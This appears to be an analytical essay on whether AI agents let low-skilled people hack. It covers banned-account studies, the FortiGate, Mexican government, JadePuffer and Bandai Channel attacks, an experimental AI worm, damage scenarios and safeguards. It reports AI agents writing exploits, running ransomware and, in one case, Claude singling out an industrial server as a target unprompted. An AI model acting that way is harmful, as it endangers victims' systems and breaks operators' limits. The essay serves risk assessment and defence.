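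The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. As with an exploit kit's market share, this share could have risen without any increase in the number of dangerous accounts. Guru and colleagues' claim that more attackers are using AI is plausible, but these percentages can't establish it.

A cut-off can also make a modest change look large. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. The researchers also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

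Some of the increase is probably real, because the kind of help people wanted also changed. Requests about developing malware and other tools fell by 12%, while requests about finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in the same network). Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

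The finding about skill is easy to overstate because the correlations are weak. Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, and this grade correlated at 0.28 with the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used correlated at 0.27 with risk. Each measure thus accounts for only 7% to 8% of the variation in risk. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30, while a group that received the maximum score for a largely automated espionage campaign used 30.

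So a long list of techniques is no longer a good sign of a dangerous attacker. But this doesn't show that beginners achieve as much as experts. Skill has a weak but positive correlation with how worrying an account looked, which is different from how many break-ins succeeded. The skill grades must also be rough, since an expert who gives an agent a one-line order may look like a beginner, and rough grades weaken the measured correlation.

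Banned accounts are also not a representative sample of attackers. They leave out people Anthropic didn't catch and everyone who used another company's model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. One person may also have held several accounts. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, which probably excluded beginners who asked for something illegal and soon gave up. Those beginners have little skill and pose little risk, so leaving them out makes skill look less important than it is.

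### Four attacks

Individual attacks can show more clearly what AI contributed, but investigators have publicly assessed the attacker's overall skill in only one of the four cases below.

| Attack | Skill without AI | What failed | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls, January–February 2026 | Low to medium | Nearly everything beyond the simplest methods | Over 600 firewalls entered; several organisations' password databases stolen |
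| Mexican government, December 2025–February 2026 | Unknown | An attempt to reach a water utility's control systems | About 195 million records stolen |
| JadePuffer ransomware, June 2026 | Unknown | Keeping the key, and perhaps getting paid | One victim's databases destroyed |
| Bandai Channel, 2025 | Unknown; the suspect is 15 | Avoiding arrest | 46,812 accounts deleted |

FortiGate firewalls control the traffic entering company networks. In under six weeks, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries, according to Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The attacker got in by finding firewalls with a login page open to the Internet and trying common passwords, not by using an exploit.

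That part didn't need AI, since Mirai had spread in much the same way in 2016. AI probably mattered more once the attacker was inside a company's network. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and suggest next steps, and once gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and asked how to get further into it. The attacker stole whole password databases from several organisations and targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before locking files. AWS mentions no ransom demand, so the attacker may never have made any money.

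The attacker could run standard hacking tools but couldn't fix a failed exploit or change the plan when a network differed from what the AI had predicted. If a target was patched, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one. The chatbots in RAND's study similarly helped novices most with the first questions in each challenge. The attacker also left plans and stolen passwords unencrypted on a public server, which let Amazon study the operation in detail.

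An attack on Mexican government agencies was already under way when the FortiGate campaign began. Gambit Security, which investigated the attack, found that the attacker had broken into at least nine public bodies, taken over hundreds of internal systems and copied 150 gigabytes of data, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026). Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* lists 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million must include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

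Expert Insights describes one hacker who combined manual techniques with AI, while Live Science describes a small group. Either way, there is little evidence that a novice was responsible. The best clue to the attacker's skill is *AI in the Breach*, in which the industrial security company Dragos analyzed more than 350 files from the break-in at Monterrey's water utility. Most were AI-written scripts, including a 17,000-line program that Claude kept improving as parts of it failed.

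While mapping the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to industrial systems and identified it as an important target without being told to, although the attacker had shown no interest in such systems. Claude then tried large numbers of passwords, but none worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems. The attacker showed no real knowledge of these systems, but that could also be true of an experienced hacker who knew a lot about office networks. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can help an attacker work in an unfamiliar field than that it can replace hacking skill.

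The companies disagree about how much ChatGPT helped. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit said the attacker asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through networks when Claude ran into problems, while OpenAI said its tools refused to comply and that it had banned the accounts. Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed stolen data and written reports in Spanish. Perhaps the models refused openly criminal requests but accepted work that looked like ordinary data analysis.

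In June 2026, an attacker's AI agent destroyed a victim's databases. The security company Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by an AI model. The agent entered one server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, then attacked a separate database server. It ran more than 600 pieces of code, and when a login failed, it found the cause and issued a working fix in 31 seconds.

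"From start to finish" overstates the agent's role. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* quotes Clark as saying that a human set up the operation, provided the servers and chose the victim. The agent also had the main password to the database server, apparently from an earlier break-in. Clark mentions planted text and captured files, so the first machine was probably a honeypot. If so, the agent's success there is weak evidence of how it would do against a real company's network. The database server, though, seems to have belonged to a real victim.

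The extortion was badly botched. The agent locked 1,342 configuration records with a random key that it displayed once and never saved, so the victim couldn't have recovered them even by paying. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to an active wallet with 737 transactions, so Clark can't rule out that the attacker controls it. The agent's claim that it copied the data before deleting it is unconfirmed.

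Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially run the same kind of operation (Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*). That may be true, but such a person might destroy the victim's database without making any money. JadePuffer suggests that agents may reduce the skill needed to do damage sooner than they reduce the skill needed to profit from it.

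The teenager's case looks more like those of the early 2000s. Japanese police arrested a 15-year-old student from Saitama, near Tokyo, over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. The attack deleted 46,812 accounts, and the student allegedly used ChatGPT to help develop the program used in it, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). The Moroccan news site Alyaoum24's *مراهق ياباني ينفذ هجوما سيبرانيا بمساعدة « تشات جي بي تي »* (2026) adds that the attack took place in 2025 and that the program exploited a vulnerability.

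The charge is obstruction of business, and there is no sign that the student wanted money. It's unclear how well the student could program or who found the vulnerability. A 15-year-old who can program might have written something similar without AI, and Jaschan wrote his worms at 17 or 18. The case shows that a teenager can do real damage with a chatbot's help, but not how much the chatbot added.

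### Other cases and the missing count

Several more cases became public during 2026. According to Kashif's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (2026), an amateur used Claude and OpenAI agents to break into 14 companies. Ahmed's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (2026) notes that AI didn't cover up all of the amateur's mistakes. Police also charged a Sydney man over a breach of court data and allege that he used ChatGPT for "coaching" and for help writing code (Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026)).

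In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites for about $50, or less than 50 cents per website, not counting the hacker's own time. As the headline suggests, the hacker may not have been a novice, but at that price an attacker can afford to target companies that previously weren't worth attacking.

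These cases don't establish a trend, because the reports count different things (firewalls, companies and websites) and nobody knows how many similar attacks went unnoticed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but skilled criminals use AI too, so novices may account for little of it. No police force or insurer seems to have published a count of AI-assisted attacks by the attacker's skill.

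The known cases probably make AI-assisted attackers look less competent than they are. Researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attacks involved basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and prompts left behind in malware. Those mistakes let investigators discover the attacks and see what AI had done. If a professional used AI and cleaned up afterwards, investigators might not be able to tell that AI was involved.

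### Do the two studies conflict?

Part of the difference comes from timing. Most of the forum threads that Hughes and colleagues read were written before 2026, when agents were weaker and fewer people used them. The FortiGate and JadePuffer attacks took place in 2026, and Anthropic's data run to March that year. But timing can't explain all of the difference, because Hughes and colleagues still found no major change in the hacking trade by July 2026.

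The studies also cover different people. Suppose a forum has 100,000 members, and 50 of them use agents to break into 20 organisations each. Having 1,000 victims is serious, but the other 99.95% of members work as they did before. Someone who reads a few hundred threads could reasonably conclude that little has happened, while someone who studies accounts banned for hacking would mostly see people like those 50 and could reasonably be alarmed.

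The evidence fairly consistently suggests that attackers who use AI still need skill. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers*, a summary of a report by the security company Check Point, describes a ransomware gang that used AI to help build a management tool in three days. A member of the gang warned others that "you still need to understand what you are doing". Experienced users on the forums said much the same, and the FortiGate attacker's failures support this view.

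Researchers still disagree about what less skilled people could do by 2026. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skill users turned to Claude for live attacks in the second half of their study, though they don't say how many. Hughes and colleagues mostly saw beginners complaining. The most likely explanation is that AI has so far mainly helped people who can already run standard tools but can't write their own, like the FortiGate attacker. They would look unskilled to Amazon's investigators but fairly experienced to a beginner on a forum. There is much less evidence that many complete beginners have started breaking into networks.

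Both studies could soon become less informative. Axios and Campus Technology both report that criminals still prefer mainstream models, partly because open-weight models are harder to run. AI companies can monitor criminals who use their mainstream models. Some criminals already steal other people's AI accounts. In one campaign, they took AI login details from more than 30,000 exposed configuration files, so the registered owner of a banned account may be another victim. If open-weight models become capable and easy enough to run, attackers could leave the monitored services, and the number of banned accounts might fall while attacks increased.

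## Applying the record to a forecast for AI

Five things limited the ready-made hacking tools of the past 30 years: somebody had to write each tool, attackers ran out of targets, access was hard to turn into money, police could shut down central services, and patches fixed the flaws they exploited. AI agents loosen some of these limits much more than others.

### Which limits still hold

The need for a toolmaker has weakened the most. As Sperisen and colleagues found, an agent can write an exploit for a known flaw on demand, and small models may be able to do so too. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor and tested the worm on a sealed-off network. It used public advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed in 2026, after the model's training had ended.

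However, the model needed a program that divides the attack into phases and supplies technical details the model lacks. The researchers wrote it because earlier evaluators had dismissed models of this size as too weak. Somebody still has to build such a program, but it then works against many flaws, while a traditional exploit works against one.

Targets should also become less scarce. Mirai's operators fought over the same devices because the program had only one way in. If each of 50 common flaws occurs independently in 1% of company networks, a tool built for one flaw can enter 1% of them, while an agent that can use any of the 50 can enter about 39%. The real gain is probably smaller, because careless companies tend to have several flaws at once. Attackers who want money are also limited to victims who can pay.

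Getting paid has changed the least. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) provides a useful way to see why. The researchers divide attacks into stages and ask how far AI reduces the time, effort and knowledge each stage takes, and whether it makes the stage easier to repeat on many targets. They compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods.

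Suppose an attack costs $2,000: $1,600 to break in and $400 to collect and launder the money. If AI makes breaking in 95% cheaper, the attack costs $480, and 83% of that goes to collecting and laundering. Making break-ins free would save only another $80. AI can write a ransom note, but laundering still takes accounts and usually accomplices. People who only want to cause damage don't face this limit.

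Whether anyone can close the service depends on where the model runs. An AI company can cut off a customer, but the experimental worm ran its model on machines it had taken over, so no company could have stopped it that way.

Patching still protects those who do it quickly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, cites Microsoft's figures for serious flaws in its Exchange mail servers in 2021. About 20% of servers were still unpatched after ten days, and fewer than 8% after 23 days. Owners probably hurried because attacks were already under way. A novice who had to wait three weeks for someone else's exploit would have missed more than 90% of the targets, but an AI agent removes that wait. Patches also don't fix weak passwords, which the FortiGate attacker used to get in.

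### Another kit, or something new

There is a good case that AI is one more kit. Novices already had cheap tools, and people have overestimated new ones before, as they did with SATAN. In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) expects "capability packaging", in which most attackers buy services that somebody else has built with AI, rather than a world of expert criminals. Exploit kits and booters spread the same way. In April 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities", according to Radio Royal's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*. If the attacks are of familiar kinds, existing defences should still stop many of them.

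The opposing argument starts with an AI agent's ability to adapt when an attack fails. If none of an exploit kit's exploits worked on a visitor's browser, the attack ended. An agent can examine the target, write a new exploit and try again. If it gets in, it can continue to the next stage, which used to require a different tool and someone who knew how to use it. An expert interviewed in Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) said that earlier worms depended on one particular bug, while an AI worm can look for any bug.

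The experimental worm is the best evidence for this view. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 machines that included Windows and Linux computers and smart devices. On average, it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The paper's percentage is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm identified.) Patching one flaw would have closed only some of the worm's routes.

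The researchers had planted common weaknesses throughout the network, so the worm would probably do worse on a well-kept one, but they also deliberately gave it no means of hiding. The worm was slow, too. It spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 38 hours on average, while Blaster doubled every nine minutes. Growth presumably slowed as the network ran out of machines, but defenders would still have had far longer to react than they did to Blaster in 2003.

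The gap Schneier describes between skill and ability is wider with an AI agent than with any earlier tool, because the user doesn't have to choose the exploit. Schneier also worries that novices who don't acquire the skill miss the moral code that comes with training. Doctors, for example, know how to poison people, but their long training also gives them a moral code.

The hacking record gives this argument little support. Fedotov, Kaye and Mirai's creators had plenty of skill and few scruples. A reader commenting under Schneier's essay suggested a better explanation, that long training puts off people with poor self-control. That fits the booter customers, many of whom gave up when paying became slightly harder. If effort rather than ethics kept such people from hacking, a tool that removes the effort will make it possible for them.

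On balance, AI looks new as a tool for breaking into systems and causing damage, but as a tool for making money it so far looks more like another hacking kit.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below compare the harm low-skilled people cause by breaking into organisations in 2028 with the harm they cause in 2026. The scenarios leave out booters and fraud. Each multiplier comes from an earlier case or is a guess.

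| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active attackers | × 1.7 (one year of booter growth) | × 2.8 (two years of booter growth) | × 30 (Mirai's operators after the leak) |
| Attempts per attacker | × 1 (guess) | × 2 (guess) | × 4 (guess) |
| Success rate | × 0.5 (guess) | × 1 (guess) | × 1 (guess) |
| Average loss per success | × 1 (guess) | × 0.5 (guess) | × 0.25 (guess) |
| Harm | × 0.85 | × 2.8 | × 30 |

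In the low scenario, the number of attackers grows for a year and then levels off, while better defences halve their success rate. That is a smaller drop than in 2016, when exploit-kit traffic fell by more than 90%. In the middle scenario, growth lasts two years and each attacker attempts attacks twice as often, close to the speed-up among novices in RAND's trial. The new attackers choose smaller victims, as most small Mirai operators did.

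The high scenario assumes that AI-assisted attackers won't run out of targets, because agents can exploit so many more flaws. If attackers had to compete for victims, as Mirai's operators competed for devices, 30 times as many attackers might cause less than twice as much harm.

The middle scenario seems the most likely, mainly because getting paid is still difficult. The high scenario is still plausible, since the FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in under six weeks.

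Converting the multipliers into money requires a starting figure for the losses novices cause, which nobody has. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Businesses' losses and recovery costs make up about $200 billion of this. If novices cause 1% of that $200 billion, which is another guess, they cost businesses $2 billion in 2026. Under the three scenarios, the figure for 2028 would be $1.7 billion, $5.6 billion or $60 billion.

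Even the high scenario would add only about 12% to the world total, much less than the uncertainty in that total. A thirtyfold rise in harm from novices might therefore not show up in global damage figures. Lukosiute and colleagues likewise conclude that the data are too poor to reveal gradual increases caused by AI. They note that a 20% rise in all cybercrime would add $100 billion, a level at which some AI companies say they would need stronger safeguards.

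### What one disaster does to the average

These totals leave out rare catastrophes. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from WannaCry at about $1 billion and from NotPetya at about $10 billion. No other data-destroying worm since 2009 has caused $1 billion in damage, so they estimate the chance of a worm that damaging at about 13% a year and the expected loss at roughly $1 billion a year. The actual losses from such worms all came in 2017. They also think that worse versions of the same two worms could have cost around $100 billion. For example, WannaCry could be stopped through a web address, and that feature was probably an accident.

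The next table adds a $100 billion worm, released by a low-skilled person, to the middle scenario.

| Chance of the worm in a year | Added to the yearly average | Middle scenario with the worm | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $5.7 billion | 99% |
| 1% | $1 billion | $6.6 billion | 90% |
| 5% | $5 billion | $10.6 billion | 60% |

If the chance of a worm is 5%, it nearly doubles the average, yet most decades would pass without one. We would therefore learn very little from ten quiet years about whether the true chance was 0.1% or 5%.

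We can't tell from history which row is right. The 13% rests on two worms that used the same leaked exploit and were released within seven weeks of each other, and states were behind both. Surveys provide a rough ceiling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 70%. Spread evenly over the years, those figures come to about 4% or 5% a year for AI disasters of every kind, including many that don't involve hacking.

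Some imagined catastrophes are also far larger than anything on record. A catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid so far, according to a report by Matthew van der Merwe summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. So 1% seems a reasonable guess for the annual probability of the $100 billion worm, and it may be too high.

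That guess would have to rise if powerful exploits became easy to make. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters to imagine that open-weight AI models without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop exploits as strong as EternalBlue within three months. The median expert then put the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the experts' estimate without such AI. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the superforecasters' estimate without it.

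Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round, so the exact numbers mean little, and the participants' reasoning is more useful. Some participants thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because they target their attacks poorly. Kaye's accidental crash of Deutsche Telekom's routers was a smaller example.

### Other models of the risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI and other organisations, use the same four factors in the most detailed published model, which appears in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They built nine attack scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and estimated how the factors change in each as AI gets better at two sets of test problems. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single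 factor explained most of the increases, and AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. In the ransomware scenarios, successful attacks increased more for small companies than for large ones.

Murray and colleagues say that these results are not a forecast. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, and a language model playing five different experts estimated the other eight. For the one scenario both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline. If the baseline allows for a few huge losses and the new estimate doesn't, the estimated average loss falls even if AI doesn't make attacks less dangerous. This partly explains why estimated harm fell in two scenarios.

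The simulated experts never treated the number of attempts per attacker as the main cause of a change, because they thought police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit attackers. The FortiGate campaign suggests they underestimated the number of attempts per attacker. The model also leaves out defenders' responses, and its makers admit that it handles rare disasters poorly.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online discussion of this method, guessed that asking experts directly about damage would work better than asking about each step. Halstead and Righetti tried both. When they asked directly about total damage from worms without better AI, the median expert estimate was about $15 billion a year, more than ten times the historical average. They found this implausible and trusted their other methods more. Direct questions are simpler, but they didn't produce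 better answers, at least in that survey.

All such models have the same problem as the scenarios above. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that models built on past data soon go out of date because attackers keep adapting to new defences.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Several forecasts are now old enough to check. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, rated how much AI would help three types of attacker at each stage of an attack over the next two years. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. The security start-up Goldilock predicted in January 2025 that malware able to spread and adapt by itself would exist within two years, according to Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025). The first of the three periods in Koch's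 May 2026 forecast, which covered six months, has just ended.

| Forecast | Due | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024 | January 2026 | AI helps less-skilled attackers most with phishing and other deception | Probably right |
| NCSC, 2024 | January 2026 | AI doesn't help them move through a network | Right for most of the period, doubtful by the end |
| NCSC, 2024 | No fixed date | Capable groups will almost certainly sell AI tools to anyone who pays | Sellers appeared, but buyers found that the tools worked badly |
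| Koch, 2026 | November 2026 | Better phishing, faster use of stolen passwords and newly published flaws | Plausible, but too vague to score |
| Goldilock, 2025 | January 2027 | Malware that adapts by itself | Right in the laboratory |
| NCSC, 2025 | 2027 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | No clear real case, but models come close in tests |

The forecast about moving through networks may have failed in early 2026, just as its two years were ending. The FortiGate attacker got help from an AI model with moving through networks at that point, but the help was limited.

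The forecast about automated attacks is harder to judge. On the British government's scale of probability words, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, so one such attack wouldn't prove the forecast wrong. The JadePuffer attack comes closest to one, but a human set it up. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack in three of its first ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Later models did much better on a harder network. None of these tests included human defenders, so the forecast may still hold for well-defended targets.

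Koch's forecast for the first period shows why forecasts need numbers. Attackers did use AI more in the second half of 2026, but a prediction of "faster" and "more convincing" attacks would have come true in almost any year. Koch also relied on the NCSC's 2025 assessment, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Estimates of what AI can do have gone out of date faster. In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of 50 challenges and none of the hard ones. They concluded that it couldn't carry out a complete attack. That was true of that model, but 13 months later it was no longer true of the best models. They also expected AI to be especially useful for avoiding detection, but in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra was barely better at this than its predecessor.

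In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the length of security tasks that models can complete, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Two newer models then exceeded both trends. In Halstead and Righetti's report, the median expert expected AI that gives moderately skilled hackers EternalBlue-like exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late.

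Recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's capabilities, but there is no comparable evidence that they have underestimated the harm. Newspapers overestimated the harm from SATAN by inferring what people would do with the tool from what it could do.

### Early access and coordinated disclosure

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview only with selected companies and organisations, including AISI. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Early access works like coordinated disclosure, because it gives software makers time to fix flaws before attackers can find them with the same model.

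In coordinated disclosure, a researcher can wait for the patch, but the head start from a restricted AI model ends when somebody else releases an equally capable one without restrictions, even if the patches aren't ready. AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months.

Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about a four-month head start for four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers. Google's Project Zero allows about as long for a single flaw. Suppose organisations patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines every 55 days. After four months, 22% of machines are still vulnerable if the patch came out on the first day, and 69% if it came out on day 90. If a model finds thousands of flaws at once, many patches will probably come out closer to day 90.

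The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the head start would reduce the risk of a very costly worm, though some respondents doubted that four months was enough. Mitra and Ransbotham's study of disclosure also suggests that the head start would help only modestly, because limited disclosure delayed attacks without reducing their total number.

### Account bans and booter seizures

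Banning an AI account resembles seizing a booter on a small scale. Banned users can open new accounts or steal somebody else's, much as half of the booters seized in December 2022 came back. But an AI company can see what a customer asks for and refuse the request before any attack takes place, while police usually learn about a booter's customers after seizing it.

Small obstacles put off many booter customers, so bans and refusals should work best on casual novices. Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected safeguards to affect mainly less skilled attackers. Criminals who earn money from attacks have more reason to find a way round safeguards. Schneier thinks having AI companies report malicious requests to the authorities could gain "a few months at best", because models on people's own computers won't send such reports. That seems too pessimistic about novices, who may stay with the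 easiest service for years, but it is probably right about determined criminals.

Nobody seems to have published research on what users do after they are banned. Anthropic could check how many of the people whose accounts Guru and colleagues studied came back, but it would miss those who switched to another model. There is also no count of AI-assisted attacks before and after bans comparable to the counts of attacks before and after booter seizures.

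### Open-weight models and leaked code

Nobody can take back an open-weight model after its release, just as nobody could take back Mirai's source code or EternalBlue. The main difference is that EternalBlue became less useful as people installed one patch, while a model can use flaws that people discover after its release. The experimental worm did so with the three flaws from 2026. An old model should therefore stay useful to attackers for longer than an old exploit, though it will fall behind defenders who have newer models.

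Mirai's history also suggests that free code reaches fewer novices than a cheap service does. Running a capable open-weight model takes suitable hardware and some technical knowledge, so many novices will wait until somebody sells easy access to it. Koch expects criminal services to package whole AI workflows between late 2027 and mid-2029. It may happen sooner, because criminals were already selling unrestricted chatbots in 2025 and would only have to replace them with better ones.

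Open-weight models also help people who defend networks or study attacks, as the worm researchers did, so they have much more legitimate use than leaked ransomware builders had. Even so, most of Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected less risk if models that could develop such powerful exploits stayed behind safeguards.

### Defenders with the same tools

AI can also find flaws for people who want to fix them. A developer who commented on Schneier's essay had just finished a six-month AI review of a company's code and expected attacks on it to become much harder. A software maker pays for such a review once, and every customer benefits. In 2004 Rescorla doubted that finding flaws was worthwhile if a program contained a nearly endless supply of them. That argument becomes much weaker if AI can find most of the serious ones.

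But customers benefit only if they install the patches, and each patch helps attackers learn about the flaw it fixes. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in a popular router, and attackers would have found only 50 of them on their own. Owners who update at once are safe from all 1,000, but attackers can now learn about all 1,000 and use them against owners who never update. The danger to those owners could rise, though not twentyfold, because one flaw may be enough to break in.

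The NCSC expects a divide of this kind. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and thought a large share of systems would fall behind. Novices will probably find most of their victims among the owners of those systems, many of them small firms, schools and households. Giving the best models to large software companies first will help these owners only if the fixes reach them automatically, as browser updates did after the exploit kits.
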